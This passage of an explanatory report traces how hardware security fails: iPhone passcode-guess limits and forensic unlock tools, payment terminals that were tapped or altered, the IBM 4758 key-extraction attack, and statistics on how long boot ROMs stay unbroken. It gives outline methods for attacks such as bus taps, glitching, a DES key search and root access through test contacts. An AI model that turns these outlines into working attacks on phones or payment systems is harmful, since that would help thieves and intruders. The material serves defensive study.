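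Press reports listed the A7 to A11 chips as affected, which covers the iPhone 5s to the iPhone X, but the public evidence is narrower. Later in 2020, the developers of the checkra1n jailbreak used the flaw on the A10 but did not get it working on the A11, possibly because Apple had improved the Enclave's memory. On earlier chips, each encrypted block has a tag that reveals alterations, but an old block with its old tag still passes. Skorobogatov had exploited the same weakness in the 5c's flash memory. From the A11 onwards, the Enclave also records which version of each block is the latest, so putting back an old one fails.

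An attacker who controls the Enclave's software can skip the waits between guesses. They still cannot read the UID, so they must make each guess on the phone itself, and each one still takes 80 milliseconds. The table above shows how long the attack takes at that rate.

Apple had added two further obstacles before Pangu's announcement. Since the A10, some keys have depended on a hash of the Enclave's software, so altered software gets different keys, as in the Xbox One's key tree. Apple's *Protecting user data in the face of attack* calls this Sealed Key Protection. But on the A10 to A12 the boot ROM supplies the hash, so an attacker who controls the boot ROM can supply a false one. On the A13 and later, a separate circuit calculates the hash. According to Apple's guide, this arrangement is meant to hold even if the Enclave's boot ROM has a vulnerability.

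The other obstacle affects recovery mode, which both checkm8 and usbliter8 need. From the A10 onwards, the Enclave's encryption circuits block access to passcode-protected data when the phone has started in that mode. checkra1n's developers encountered this protection on iOS 14 and used Pangu's flaw to disable it on the A10.

### Moving the counter to another chip

On older phones, the Enclave keeps records in a small memory chip called an EEPROM, separate from the main flash memory, so copying the flash memory as Skorobogatov did would not reset them. He had suggested trying his attack on phones up to the iPhone 6 Plus because they used the same type of flash chip, but on those models he would probably have had to copy the EEPROM too. According to Apple's guide, the EEPROM has no security features beyond being wired only to the Enclave.

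With the A12 in 2018, Apple replaced it with what it calls a Secure Storage Component. This chip has its own boot ROM, a secret key, a random number generator and sensors for physical tampering, and it encrypts its communication with the Enclave. A second generation followed in autumn 2020 and took over the counting. It holds a record that Apple calls a counter lockbox, containing a random number, a count, a maximum, and a verifier for checking the passcode. A guess now works like this:

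1. The Enclave mixes the guess with the UID and sends the result, E, to the storage chip.
2. The storage chip adds one to the count. If the count is now above the maximum, it erases the lockbox, and with it the only means of decrypting the files.
3. Otherwise it combines E with its own secret key and the random number. This gives two values, a verifier and a secret.
4. If the verifier matches the stored one, the chip returns the secret and sets the count back to zero. The Enclave needs that secret to unlock the files.

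The storage chip counts each guess before checking it, so cutting the power after a wrong one doesn't remove that guess from the count. The chip never stores the secret, so an attacker who reads out its memory still has to find the passcode, using the keys of both the storage chip and the Secure Enclave.

The main gain is that an attacker now has to defeat both the Enclave and the storage chip. A hijacked Enclave can send guesses at any speed, but the storage chip blocks it after ten. An Enclave exploit is little help in attacking the storage chip.

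Apple documented the change only in February 2021, according to MacRumors' *Apple Made Sudden Security Changes to its Chips in Fall 2020* (2021). Apple seems to have been in a hurry, because it put the new storage chip into products with older processors, such as an iPad with the A12, instead of waiting for a new generation. Pangu's announcement came only a few months before the chip appeared, too short a time to design one, so Apple had probably learned of an attack, or foreseen one, well before the announcement.

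| iPhone | Main chip | Where the Enclave keeps its records | Public break of the main boot ROM | Public flaw in the Enclave's boot ROM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5c | A6 | No Enclave | checkm8 | Not applicable |
| 6 to 7 | A8 to A10 | EEPROM | checkm8 | Reported 2020, used on the A10 |
| 8 and X | A11 | EEPROM | checkm8 | Reported 2020, no public use known |
| XS, XR and 11 | A12 and A13 | Storage chip, first generation | usbliter8 | None known |
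| 12 and later | A14 and later | Storage chip with counter lockboxes | None known | None known |

Cellebrite's 2024 tables fit this pattern. The company could guess passcodes on the iPhone XR and 11 but had not managed to on the iPhone 12 or later. The new storage chip is a likely reason, but the tables don't isolate its effect. The A14 also stopped the USB controller from overwriting the boot ROM's memory, a flaw Cellebrite may have needed to begin its attack.

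### Phones unlocked once since start-up

Most seized phones are switched on and have been unlocked at least once since they started, a state forensic firms call "after first unlock". The Enclave has already received the correct passcode, and it keeps the keys to most files available until the phone restarts, even when the screen is locked. Otherwise the phone could not show who is calling or save an incoming message. An attacker who exploits the operating system in this state can get those files decrypted without guessing the passcode, so the guess counter gives no protection.

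Before first unlock, the same exploit yields little, because those keys do not exist yet. The attacker has to guess the passcode.

Apple has therefore tried to make the software of a locked phone hard to reach, and to shorten the time the keys stay available. Since iOS 11.4.1, released in July 2018, the USB port stops carrying data an hour after the owner last locked the phone, and only charges the battery. Police then had an hour to connect a tool such as GrayKey, where previously they had no time limit. In February 2025 Apple fixed a software flaw that let someone holding a locked phone turn the restriction off, and said it might have been used against specific people in an extremely sophisticated attack.

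In 2024 Apple added an automatic restart to iOS 18, which returns a phone to the state before first unlock if nobody has unlocked it for 72 hours. The change most affects police laboratories with a backlog, which could previously keep a phone charged for months until Cellebrite supported the installed version of iOS. Now they have three days before they have to guess the passcode, and the storage chip in an iPhone 12 or later allows ten guesses.

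### The position in late 2026

The forensic firms now advertise ways round both measures. According to Washenko (2026), in *Police may have new ways to access data on locked iPhones*, Magnet Forensics demonstrated how to get round the restart in a training video for police, which was reported on 1 October 2026. TechRadar's *‘We’re gonna be able to preserve that data for an infinite amount* takes its headline from the claim. According to MacDailyNews' *GrayKey maker claims tools can hold seized iPhones in unlockable state* (2026), the method keeps a phone unlockable past the 72 hours. If so, police would still have to connect the tool before the restart, but could then wait for an exploit as they used to. No outside researcher has confirmed the claim, and the reports do not list the models it covers.

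Three weeks later, Schneier (2026), in *Possible new Cellebrite iPhone Radio Zero-Day*, drew attention to a confidential Cellebrite document leaked to the blogger Justin.sh. It describes Advanced Unlocks, a product for phones that have been unlocked at least once since they last started. The product uses a dedicated device with a range of about 8 metres, and works even when the owner has turned on Stolen Device Protection, a setting that tightens the USB restrictions. A range in metres suggests an attack by radio, which would make restrictions on the USB socket irrelevant. Schneier calls it only a possible zero-day, meaning a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. A press release confirms that Cellebrite has a new product of this name, but the leaked document is the only source for the range and the method.

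On 31 March, Cellebrite (2026) announced "support for iPhone 17 and iOS 26", six months after both came out. Support could mean guessing the passcode, reading a phone in the state after first unlock, or just copying data from a phone whose passcode the police already have. The press release does not specify which, although the company's tables make such distinctions. None of these announcements includes a claim that anyone can get past the storage chip's counter on an iPhone 12 or later.

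The older A12 and A13 phones are more vulnerable because, since June 2026, anyone with the published usbliter8 code has been able to take over their main processor. Paganini (2026), in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*, wrote on 22 June that nobody had yet demonstrated an attack on the Enclave by this route, and no public attack was known by December. An attacker would still have to find a flaw in the Enclave and bypass its block on unlocking data after the phone starts in recovery mode.

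Somebody had probably got past the Enclave's limit privately years earlier. On the iPhone XR and 11, the Enclave enforces the waits between guesses, and the first-generation storage chip has no counter of its own. Cellebrite offered to guess passcodes on both models in its April 2024 table, so it must have had some way past the limit. It labelled the method "Supersonic BF", for brute force. A user in the forum thread *Claims made by forensics companies, their capabilities, and how GrapheneOS fares* guesses that this means about 12 tries a second, which is plausible because 80 milliseconds per try allows 12.5 a second. At that rate, trying every six-digit passcode would take less than a day.

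Court papers from July 2026 suggest the same. Magnet Forensics sued Paradigm Shift, the firm that published usbliter8, and one of its researchers. The complaint, quoted in 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed* (2026), alleges that this researcher worked for Magnet from November 2023 to November 2024 on a secret capability that was "in substance" the same as usbliter8. Chawake's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the exploit taken down. The complaint gives only Magnet's side, and Magnet needs to show that it had the secret first. But Magnet sells access to phones, so it has little to gain from falsely claiming a capability that its own lawsuit makes public.

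If the complaint is accurate, Magnet could attack the A12's boot ROM by November 2024, about six years after the chip's launch. The public learned of the flaw 19 months later. Cellebrite's table suggests that the real gap was at least 26 months and that it also applied to the Enclave's guess limit. On the public record, nobody has broken that limit on the A12.

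## Payment terminals: cases that erase their keys when opened

Payment terminals, unlike consoles and phones, have a tamper-responding enclosure that erases the keys inside when opened. A terminal should therefore stop working if someone attacks it the way Sergei Skorobogatov attacked the iPhone 5c, when he took the memory chip off the circuit board, put it on a connector and switched the phone back on.

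A terminal stores keys that protect its messages to the bank, and it handles the customer's card details and PIN during each payment. In the public record, the keys have held up fairly well, but thieves and researchers have repeatedly obtained card details and PINs without the keys.

### How a case erases its keys

Fuses and flash memory keep their contents without power, so an attacker could open the case and take as long as needed to read any keys stored in them. Terminals therefore keep their keys in static RAM, which loses its contents without power, and a battery supplies it when the terminal is unplugged. According to Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, early bank security modules ran this supply through switches under the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys.

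A lid switch does not stop someone who drills through the side. Makers responded with a mesh, one or more fine conductors that zigzag across a circuit board or a flexible sheet. The lines are so close together that a drill should break one or join two. Makers also pot the most sensitive chips, which means setting them in a block of hard, opaque resin. When a drill cuts a wire in the mesh, the following should happen:

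1. A monitoring circuit, which runs on the battery, detects that current no longer flows through the wire.
2. The circuit overwrites the keys, cuts the power to the memory, or does both.
3. The terminal stops taking payments until someone authorised loads new keys.

All this must finish before the attacker can get to the memory or disable the circuit:

time to detect + time to erase < time to reach the memory

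A circuit that overwrites 1,000 bytes at one byte per microsecond would finish in a thousandth of a second, while a person with a drill and a probe needs at least several seconds. However, an attacker may be able to make the memory keep its contents.

An attacker could try to defeat the erasure by freezing the device, then cutting it open and moving the memory chips to another circuit. Below about −20°C, static RAM can hold data for several seconds without power, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen for minutes. Better devices therefore have a temperature sensor that triggers the erasure before the memory gets too cold.

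Another problem is that memory holding the same key for years can retain a lasting trace of it. In one security module, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to the old key's values when the power came back. For a 56-bit key, of the kind banks then used with the cipher DES, that leaves about six wrong bits. The attacker doesn't know which six, but the number of ways to choose them is only

56! / (6! × 50!) ≈ 32 million

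A computer can try that many keys in seconds, but without the trace it would have to search 72 million billion. Designers can prevent the trace by moving the key around in memory.

Sensitive alarms also go off by mistake. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, and Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that didn't work when they arrived. A maker of cheap terminals has to avoid false alarms, so it can't make every sensor as sensitive as possible.

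A skilled attacker can sometimes get past a wire embedded in resin. In 2018 Skorobogatov used acid and masking to expose a battery-powered chip in a Vasco Digipass 270, a small security device, while the circuit was live.

### The 2008 study of two certified terminals

In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, two of the most widely used terminals in Britain. They bought two of each online for under $20 apiece, one to take apart and one to attack.

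Both models had passed Visa's security evaluation, which required a terminal to meet only one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or inserting a PIN-stealing device would trigger detection, take more than ten hours, or cost more than $25,000. Drimer and colleagues found that neither model met any of the four.

The Ingenico had a switch that detected when the case was opened, contacts beneath the keypad panel, and a mesh that filled a whole layer of its circuit board. Its maker had surrounded the contacts with a ring connected to the battery, presumably to stop anyone defeating them by injecting a conductive liquid. The Dione had fewer sensors, but its maker had potted the processor and keypad together, which made it harder to record key presses. These measures mostly worked, and both terminals protected their stored keys fairly well.

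The weakness was the connection between the terminal and the chip on the customer's card. At the start of a payment, the card sends the terminal its details, including a copy of the data on its magnetic stripe. The terminal later sends the PIN to the card to be checked. In Britain neither message was encrypted. Anyone who recorded both could make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and use it with the correct PIN in a country that had not adopted chip cards.

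On each terminal, this connection ran within reach of a place the sensors did not cover. The Ingenico had a compartment that its owner could open to add accessory cards, and the researchers tapped the line from there with a bent paperclip. They reached the Dione's line with a needle through the back, which had no mesh. With practice, attaching a tap took minutes, and the terminal kept working normally. In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, their summary of the study, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson wrote that the equipment for recording and analysing payments cost a couple of hundred pounds. They also demonstrated the attack in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, capturing the card details and PIN of a journalist who had agreed to it.

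A terminal can hardly detect such a tap, because a good probe barely changes the signal. Harrison and colleagues point out that electrical sensors depend on how much an attack disturbs a circuit, and few researchers have measured that disturbance. Encryption protects a message however subtle the tap is. Harrison's team advises designers to encrypt whatever they can, then use sensors to protect parts that cannot use encryption, such as push-buttons. On a payment terminal, that would mean encrypting the messages to and from the card and using the enclosure to protect the keypad.

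EMV, the international standard for chip cards, already let a terminal encrypt the PIN, but only if the card could do public-key cryptography. British banks had issued cheaper cards that could not. Drimer and colleagues estimate that this saved perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts, or $70 million in all.

Better cards would have stopped an attacker who only listened to the messages, but perhaps not one who altered them. Each card first sends the terminal a list of the PIN-checking methods it supports. On eight of the 15 cards the researchers examined, no signature protected this list, so a device on the line could alter it to make the terminal send the PIN unencrypted.

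The researchers also proposed an attack they had not built, in which a thin circuit inside the card slot would sit between the card and the terminal's contacts. It would avoid every sensor because it would stay outside the protected part of the case. They doubted that any compact, cheap terminal could prevent this. If they were right, no maker could meet the requirement in Visa's test.

The researchers argued that the terminals failed because nobody had worked out what the whole case needed to protect. An industry insider told them that each part of a closely related product met or exceeded best practice, but that its designers had no guidance on how the parts fitted together. Reading the documentation was not a realistic remedy, because the core EMV specification ran to 726 pages, its test documents to 2,126 and Visa's additions to 810, a total of 3,662 pages before any bank's private rules.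 The researchers proposed a document of a few pages that traces each secret across every boundary it crosses. Such a document would have made the PIN's path from the terminal to the card immediately obvious.

### How makers, certifiers and banks responded

Drimer and colleagues sent a draft to five organisations in November 2007. Visa never acknowledged it, although someone there downloaded the paper. Ingenico did not answer the researchers' questions. Verifone, which by then owned Dione, referred them to the other organisations.

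APACS, the British banks' trade association, replied that it would leave the terminals in use. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers described, that criminals had simpler methods, and that very few terminals had been compromised. The researchers countered that defendants in two criminal cases then under way were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. APACS also said that all cards issued since January 2008 carried altered stripe data, which makes a copy less useful. The researchers tested new cards in February and found that some still held an exact copy of the stripe.

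The Ingenico also had an approval that mentioned Common Criteria, an international certification scheme in which laboratories rate how difficult an attack would be. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that ran the scheme in Britain, said the terminal had been "evaluated" but not "certified", so the agency had never overseen the work. APACS had approved the terminal based on a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name.

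The maker normally chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. Drimer and colleagues suggested that certification bodies pay outsiders a reward for each flaw they find in an approved product, $10,000 or $100,000 depending on the level of assurance. A careless approval would then cost the certifier money. They also noted that makers had offered more than 200 types of terminal in Europe, and that theirs was the first published evaluation. The lack of public reports of flaws before 2008 is therefore very weak evidence that terminals were secure.

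### The petrol-station fraud of 2006

Criminals had altered terminals well before the study. In May 2006 Shell stopped accepting chip-and-PIN payments at 600 of its petrol stations in Britain. According to The Independent, thieves had taken more than £1 million and police had arrested eight people. Finextra's *UK banks rocked by £1 million Chip & PIN card cloning fraud* reports that investigators had found altered card readers at three stations and that hundreds of customers had lost money. The terminals' sensors did not reveal the fraud, which NS Energy says came to light when customers noticed money missing from their accounts.

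An APACS spokeswoman said the terminals "are supposed to shut down, so that has obviously failed". It never became clear how the thieves prevented the shutdown. NS Energy reports that police suspected people posing as engineers. In *The mythical tamper-proof PIN pad?*, a post by the Cambridge security group on Light Blue Touchpaper, a reader quotes a press account in which the false engineers took terminals away for repair and returned them with a recording device inside. The account's anonymous source thought the impostors had either a program that reset the alarm or parts from an earlier version of the terminal.

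The post gives two possible explanations, added hardware and altered software. Shell's terminals, made by Trintech, ran Linux, and their owner could manage them remotely. The card's magnetic stripe passed a reader even when the customer was paying by chip, so thieves did not need to tap the chip's connection. Three stations were affected, which fits added hardware better than a remote attack on the whole network. The suspension at all 600 stations suggests that Shell could not tell remotely which terminals had been tampered with.

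The thieves withdrew cash, so they had both card details and PINs, although they could have watched some PINs on security cameras. They did not need the terminal's keys. Shell went back to magnetic stripes for some months, and Trintech sold its terminal business to Verifone.

### Terminals altered before the shops received them

In 2008 investigators found supermarket terminals that had been altered, probably before delivery. ePayment News' *More on Doctored POS Machines Made in China* (2008), a reprint of a newspaper report from that October, gives the fullest account. A small extra card behind the main circuit board recorded card numbers and PINs. Once a day it connected to a server in Lahore, Pakistan, uploaded the data and received instructions on what to steal next.

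Investigators found hundreds of these terminals in Britain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark. Early estimates put the losses at $50 million to $100 million. A person close to British law enforcement named Asda, Tesco and Sainsbury's as affected. Sainsbury's denied it, Asda declined to comment, and Tesco said it had tested its terminals and was confident they were now secure.

The thieves avoided attention by copying few cards from each terminal. A terminal sent only five to ten card numbers on average, and the thieves could instruct it to copy every tenth payment or to stop for a while. If 300 terminals each sent seven numbers a day, the thieves would receive 2,100 a day, but only a small fraction of the cards used at each supermarket checkout would be copied. Banks normally trace card fraud by looking for a shop that the victims have in common, which is much harder to spot when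 so few of its customers are affected.

In March 2008 MasterCard saw signs of fraud in northern England, and a security guard at a British supermarket reported odd static on his mobile phone. The police eventually connected the two observations, which led to the discovery of the altered terminals. The terminals looked normal, but the extra card made them about four ounces (110 grams) heavier, so teams travelled round Europe weighing thousands of terminals on precision scales. According to American Banker's *Chip and PIN fraudsters target our supermarkets*, a MasterCard spokesman said the only alternative was to tear the machines apart.

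According to the same article, the gangs probably got into the Chinese factories, altered the terminals as they came off the production line, and resealed them. Investigators had not identified the culprits at the time, so the location of the tampering is less certain than the tampering itself. Tampering at the factory would explain why the enclosure failed, because a case that erases its keys protects nothing until someone has loaded the keys and switched on the sensors. Once the maker had armed the terminal with the extra card inside, the sensors would have treated that state as normal.

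Joel Brenner, then the top US counterintelligence official, said that a few years earlier only a foreign intelligence service could have managed an operation like this. In Finextra's *Fraudsters rigging Chip and PIN terminals to steal data*, he called on manufacturers to do more testing and protect their supply chains.

Collecting data from bugged terminals became easier. According to Krebs on Security (2013), forensic examiners in October 2012 looked at terminals from a major US retailer that had been altered to transmit stolen data by Bluetooth. A reader of Light Blue Touchpaper had suggested this method in 2006, explaining that a thief could collect the data by walking into the shop.

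### Flaws in the software and maintenance ports

Sensors in a terminal's case do not protect it against errors in its software. At the Black Hat conference in July 2012, a researcher named Nils inserted a specially prepared payment card into a terminal. The terminal reported an invalid card, but the card had exploited a programming error to run the researcher's code in the payment application, where it collected the details of later customers' cards, according to eWeek. The code could presumably also have prompted customers for their PINs. The maker was working on a fix at the time.

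In the same year the Berlin company Security Research Labs attacked the Hypercom Artema Hybrid, then the most widely used terminal in Germany. SRLabs' *Payment terminals allow for remote PIN capture and card cloning* calls terminals the Achilles heel of cashless payment. Bitdefender explains that an attacker could take over the Artema by exploiting a buffer overflow over its network connection. The terminal had a security module to protect PINs, but the attackers bypassed it and recorded PINs as customers swiped their cards. This probably worked because the module protected only key presses that the terminal's software had declared to be a PIN. The attackers controlled that software, so they could ask for the PIN as ordinary input.

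SRLabs later found a flaw in a German protocol that connects terminals to shop tills. The protocol includes a command for reading PINs remotely, which requires a valid signature. On some terminals, attackers could work out a valid signature from a timing side channel without extracting the signing key. Many terminals shared that key, so a signature obtained from a weak model also worked on better ones. This was a class break, as with the shared key in the first Xbox.

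By 2020 researchers had found ways to make Verifone and Ingenico terminals send the payment network whatever data an attacker chose, which made it possible to forge or alter transactions. An attacker who controls the software can generally make the terminal use its keys and doesn't need to read them.

Newer terminals often run Android or another form of Linux. SRLabs examined an Android terminal that let a computer open a command line over USB. Its maker had also set up the start-up signature checks incorrectly. The researchers gained full control with an exploit for the terminal's MediaTek chip that had been public since 2020. They could then install their own programs and intercept card data.

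The terminal's case may also leave a maintenance port exposed. Hackaday's *Aaron Christophel Brings DOOM To Payment Terminal* (2023) describes an attack on the SumUp Solo, a handheld terminal. Lifting its shield erases the payment keys, so Christophel slid acupuncture needles underneath and touched two contacts that engineers use for testing. The contacts gave him root access, or full control of the terminal's Linux system, without a password, and he used it to run the video game Doom.

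In 2025 the engineer Stefan Gloor reported root access to a Worldline Yomani XR terminal through a similar port, which he could reach without triggering the sensors. He concluded that the Linux system handled networking and updates, while a separate, protected processor handled cards and PINs. In *Point of Fail*, Bongiorni describes attacking the same model, starting from a photograph he took in a shop. He located the sensors and test contacts using the maker's filings with the US communications regulator. He then bought a cheap used terminal and got root access through the contacts and also over the network, again without a password. A search engine for internet-connected devices listed at least 61 of these terminals.

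Bongiorni copied the terminal's files, including, according to a picture caption, the payment application and its keys. He does not say what those keys do, but if Gloor is right about the separate processor, they probably do not protect PINs. Bongiorni also warns that attackers could intercept payment data, but he does not demonstrate it, and his article appears on the blog of a company that sells the tool he used.

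| Case | Way in | Card data or PIN | Protected keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell terminals, 2006 | Altered terminals, method unknown | Both | Unknown |
| Ingenico i3300 and Dione Xtreme, 2008 | Tap on the card's connection | Both | Not reached |
| European supermarkets, 2008 | Extra circuit fitted before delivery | Both | Unknown |
| Terminal shown at Black Hat, 2012 | Prepared payment card | Card data | Not shown |
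| Artema Hybrid, 2012 | Network | Both | Bypassed |
| German till protocol | Signatures found by timing | PIN | Signature obtained without the key |
| Android terminal | USB port | Card data | Not shown |
| SumUp Solo, 2023 | Test contacts under the shield | Not shown | Not shown |
| Yomani XR, 2025 and after | Test contacts and network | Not shown | Some keys copied, purpose unclear |

No attacker in the table cut through a mesh and read a key before the circuit erased it. Criminals may have done so secretly, but they had little reason to try, because a terminal's keys protect only that terminal's messages, while a tap captures each customer's card details and PIN.

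### Approvals that expire

The card companies now approve terminals through a joint body, the PCI Security Standards Council, under a standard called PCI PTS. The council revises the standard every few years, and each approval expires with the version it was granted under, so a model approved later under the same version gets less time. Approvals under version 3, published in 2010, expired in April 2021 after a one-year extension. Later versions have also run for about ten years.

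Expiry mainly stops shops from buying more terminals of an old model. Each card company decides how long shops may keep using the terminals they already have, so some may remain in service after their approval ends. Still, the industry has accepted that a design that passes today's tests will not be good enough indefinitely. Console makers set no expiry date, so an old Xbox can stay in use for as long as it works.

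The standard has changed in response to attacks. Grant Thornton New Zealand (2025) reports that version 4 required stronger inspection of terminals on their way from the factory and features that reveal tampering. That version also tightened the checks on software and updates, and required terminals to reinitialise their memory every day. Code that exists only in working memory should therefore last a day at most.

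A separate PCI standard for businesses that handle cards requires shops to keep a list of their terminals with serial numbers, inspect them regularly for signs of tampering or substitution, and check the identity of anyone who claims to be a repair engineer. These rules address what reportedly happened at Shell. They would have been less effective against the terminals of 2008, which looked normal and carried the right serial numbers. The inspections also depend on shops being honest. Drimer and colleagues criticised banks for assuming that merchants are honest, when some are corrupt and criminals can threaten staff.

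### The IBM 4758: a sound case with a faulty command set

A bank's security module protects far more than a shop terminal does, because its keys can expose the PINs of all the bank's customers. Makers can therefore spend much more on the case. The IBM 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, was the first product to pass the highest level of the US government's test for tamper resistance. Anderson describes devices below that level as much less secure, and experts could often attack them easily.

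According to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, the module's protective mesh consists of four overlapping zigzag patterns inside a urethane sheet, set in a chemically similar material. An attacker who cuts into it has trouble finding the conductors and is very likely to damage them while removing the surrounding material. Sensors detect cold and X-rays, both of which can make memory retain its data. A solid aluminium shield and a power supply filter reduce the information that leaks through radio signals and power use.

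No public physical break of the 4758 is known, and none was known in November 2001, according to the Cambridge page. Anderson and his students tried hard to break the module between 2000 and 2005, and in 2020 he wrote that they had never worked out how to defeat its hardware. This is stronger evidence of physical security than most devices have, because capable people tried for years and reported failure. However, it comes mainly from one group, and a bank's module normally stands in a guarded room, which gives thieves fewer opportunities to attack it. IBM's later 4765 kept much the same design, and some proposals for AI chips would use similar enclosures.

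The same Cambridge group did extract keys from a 4758 by using its commands. Most banks ran an IBM program called CCA on the module to answer requests from the bank's computer. Extracting a key is supposed to require several people acting together, but according to a post on the Bugtraq mailing list, the attack needed about 20 minutes with the module, one employee's permission to combine parts of keys, a standard $995 circuit board, and about two days of computing.

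The method takes advantage of how short DES keys are. The attacker has the module encrypt one known value under each of many keys, then tries possible keys on the circuit board and compares every result with the whole list. Finding any one of N keys takes, on average, about

2^56 / N

tries. With 16,384 keys on the list, that comes to 4.4 trillion. A board that tests 33 million keys a second needs about 37 hours, compared with some 70 years for a list of one. The attacker can then ask the module to export its other keys, encrypted under the key that the board has found. Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, reduced the time at the module to a single 10-minute session. An earlier version of the attack had existed only in theory and did not fit how banks really work. They also had to find the key within a few days, before the bank's monitoring might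 reveal them.

The flaws were in the list of commands that CCA accepted, which was largely inherited from older equipment that banks still needed to support. Nobody opened the case, and the 4758's operating system, which IBM had formally verified, was sound. Anderson adds that most competing modules were worse, and that Visa sometimes required new commands that introduced weaknesses into every maker's products at once.

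Other modules have also failed through their software. The Luna CA3 contained code that let anyone introduce a key and use it to authorise the export of other keys. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune sent malformed data to an emulator of a Gemalto module, which the maker supplied to programmers, and found an overflow. They confirmed it on a real module and permanently installed their own software, which could download every secret inside.

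## Comparing the times and what explains them

Attackers who took card details and PINs from payment terminals rarely needed to defeat a root of trust, so most terminals have no defeat date to compare. Consoles and phones usually have two dates: when somebody first publicly ran code the maker had not approved, and when somebody first publicly defeated the root of trust. The second came 20 months after the first on the Xbox One and almost five years after on the Xbox 360.

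Times in the table run from the month a device went on sale to the month its defeat was published. The table includes Sony's PlayStation Vita, a handheld console released in December 2011, because its main attacker recorded when he succeeded. "None" means no defeat was publicly known by December 2026. The iPhone rows cover the main processor, not the Secure Enclave.

| Device and launch | First public unapproved code | First public defeat of the root of trust | How the root fell | Who did it | Later revisions |
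|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2, 2000 | By May 2002 (about 2 years) | September 2026 (26 years) | Opened chip, then software error | Hobbyist | Unknown |
| Xbox, November 2001 | About 4 months, by Steil's count | May 2002 (6 months) | Tapped bus | Doctoral student | Fell |
| Xbox 360, November 2005 | December 2006 (13 months) | August 2011 (5 years 9 months) | Glitch | Hobbyists | Fell |
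| PlayStation 3, November 2006 | January 2010 (3 years 2 months) | December 2010 (4 years 1 month) | Software error and faulty signatures | Hobbyists | Hypervisor fell on a late model |
| PlayStation Vita, December 2011 | June 2015 (3 years 6 months) | By February 2019 (7 years 2 months) | Glitch | Hobbyists | Unknown |
| PlayStation 4, November 2013 | By December 2017 (4 years 1 month) | Support chip only, by 2018 | Not applicable | Hobbyists | Support chip fell |
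| Xbox One, November 2013 | July 2024 (10 years 8 months) | March 2026 (12 years 4 months) | Two glitches | Lone researcher | Stand: One S 10 years 4 months, Series X 6 years 1 month |
| Switch, March 2017 | By April 2018 | April 2018 (13 months) | Software error | Several groups | Fell to glitching in about a year |
| PlayStation 5, November 2020 | October 2022 (23 months) | Keys only, December 2025 (5 years 1 month) | Not published | Unknown | Unknown |
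| Switch 2, June 2025 | October 2026 (16 months) | None (18 months so far) | Not applicable | Not applicable | None yet |
| iPhone 4S to X (A5 to A11), 2011 to 2017 | Before 2019 | September 2019 (2 years to 7 years 11 months) | Software error | Hobbyist | See next row |
| iPhone XS (A12), September 2018 | Before 2026 | June 2026 (7 years 9 months) | Faulty USB controller | Security firm | A13 fell, A14 stands after 6 years 2 months |
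| Ingenico i3300 and Dione Xtreme, launch unknown | None, but card data and PINs taken in 2008 | None | Not applicable | Academics | Unknown |

Some of these entries are open to argument. GliGli's glitch hit an early loader on the Xbox 360, not the boot ROM, but no update could repair it. The PlayStation 5's keys leaked late on 31 December 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak*. They let people decrypt start-up software but not replace it, so if only a boot ROM break counts, that console has lasted at least 6 years and 1 month. fail0verflow's *PS4 Aux Hax 4* describes decrypting the whole start-up chain of the PlayStation 4's southbridge, a support chip that keeps working while the console is in rest mode. The southbridge's root of trust is not the one that protects games.

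### Devices that nobody has broken yet

The Xbox One S went on sale in August 2016. Pure Xbox and The Daily Perspective's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* (2026) both report that Gaasedelen's attack does not work on it. Its boot ROM has lasted at least 10 years and 4 months in public, but nobody knows how long it will last in total. Statisticians call such a record censored, and dropping it or treating it as a failure makes the average wrong.

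We can use seven chips to estimate the chance that a boot ROM goes ten years without a public break. Those in the Switch, A12 and Xbox One have been publicly broken, while those in the Switch 2, A14, Xbox Series X and Xbox One S have not. One of the three broken chips lasted ten years, which gives an estimate of 33%. If we treat the other four as broken today, the estimate is two in seven, or 29%, because chips then count as failures just for being less than ten years old.

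The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, looks at each break and asks what share of the chips that had been on sale that long survived it. When the Switch's boot ROM fell at 13 months, six of seven survived that age. Only three chips have reached 7 years and 9 months, the age at which the A12 fell, and two of them got past it:

6/7 × 2/3 = 0.57

So the estimate is 57%, nearly double the figure from broken chips alone, but it depends heavily on which consoles we count. If we leave out the Xbox One S because it is only a revision of the Xbox One, the estimate drops to 42%. If we keep the One S and add the revised Switch, which was broken after about a year, it is 50%.

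A failure rate has the same problem. The seven chips have spent about 45 years on sale between them and suffered three breaks, or one break every 15 years. If breaks arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of lasting t years is

e^(−λt)

which gives 51% for ten years. But three events are compatible with anything from one break every 5 years to one every 73 (the usual 95% range), and the chance of lasting ten years then lies anywhere between 14% and 87%.

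Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes the seven chips are independent. The One S descends from the Xbox One, and the A14 may contain the same faulty USB controller as the A12. Adding the A5 to A11 would add seven chips and seven breaks, but these aren't independent either, because all seven breaks came from one address that Apple forgot to clear. The rate is also probably not constant, since attackers' tools improve while the chips stay the same.

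People make practical decisions on censored records. On the day checkm8 came out, the security company Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians to switch to a phone with an A12 or newer chip, in *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019). This was good advice, since checkm8 did not work on those phones. But the A12 had been on sale for only a year and the A13 for a week, so their clean records were very weak evidence of how they would hold up over the years people would use them.

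### Attacks that existed before anyone published them

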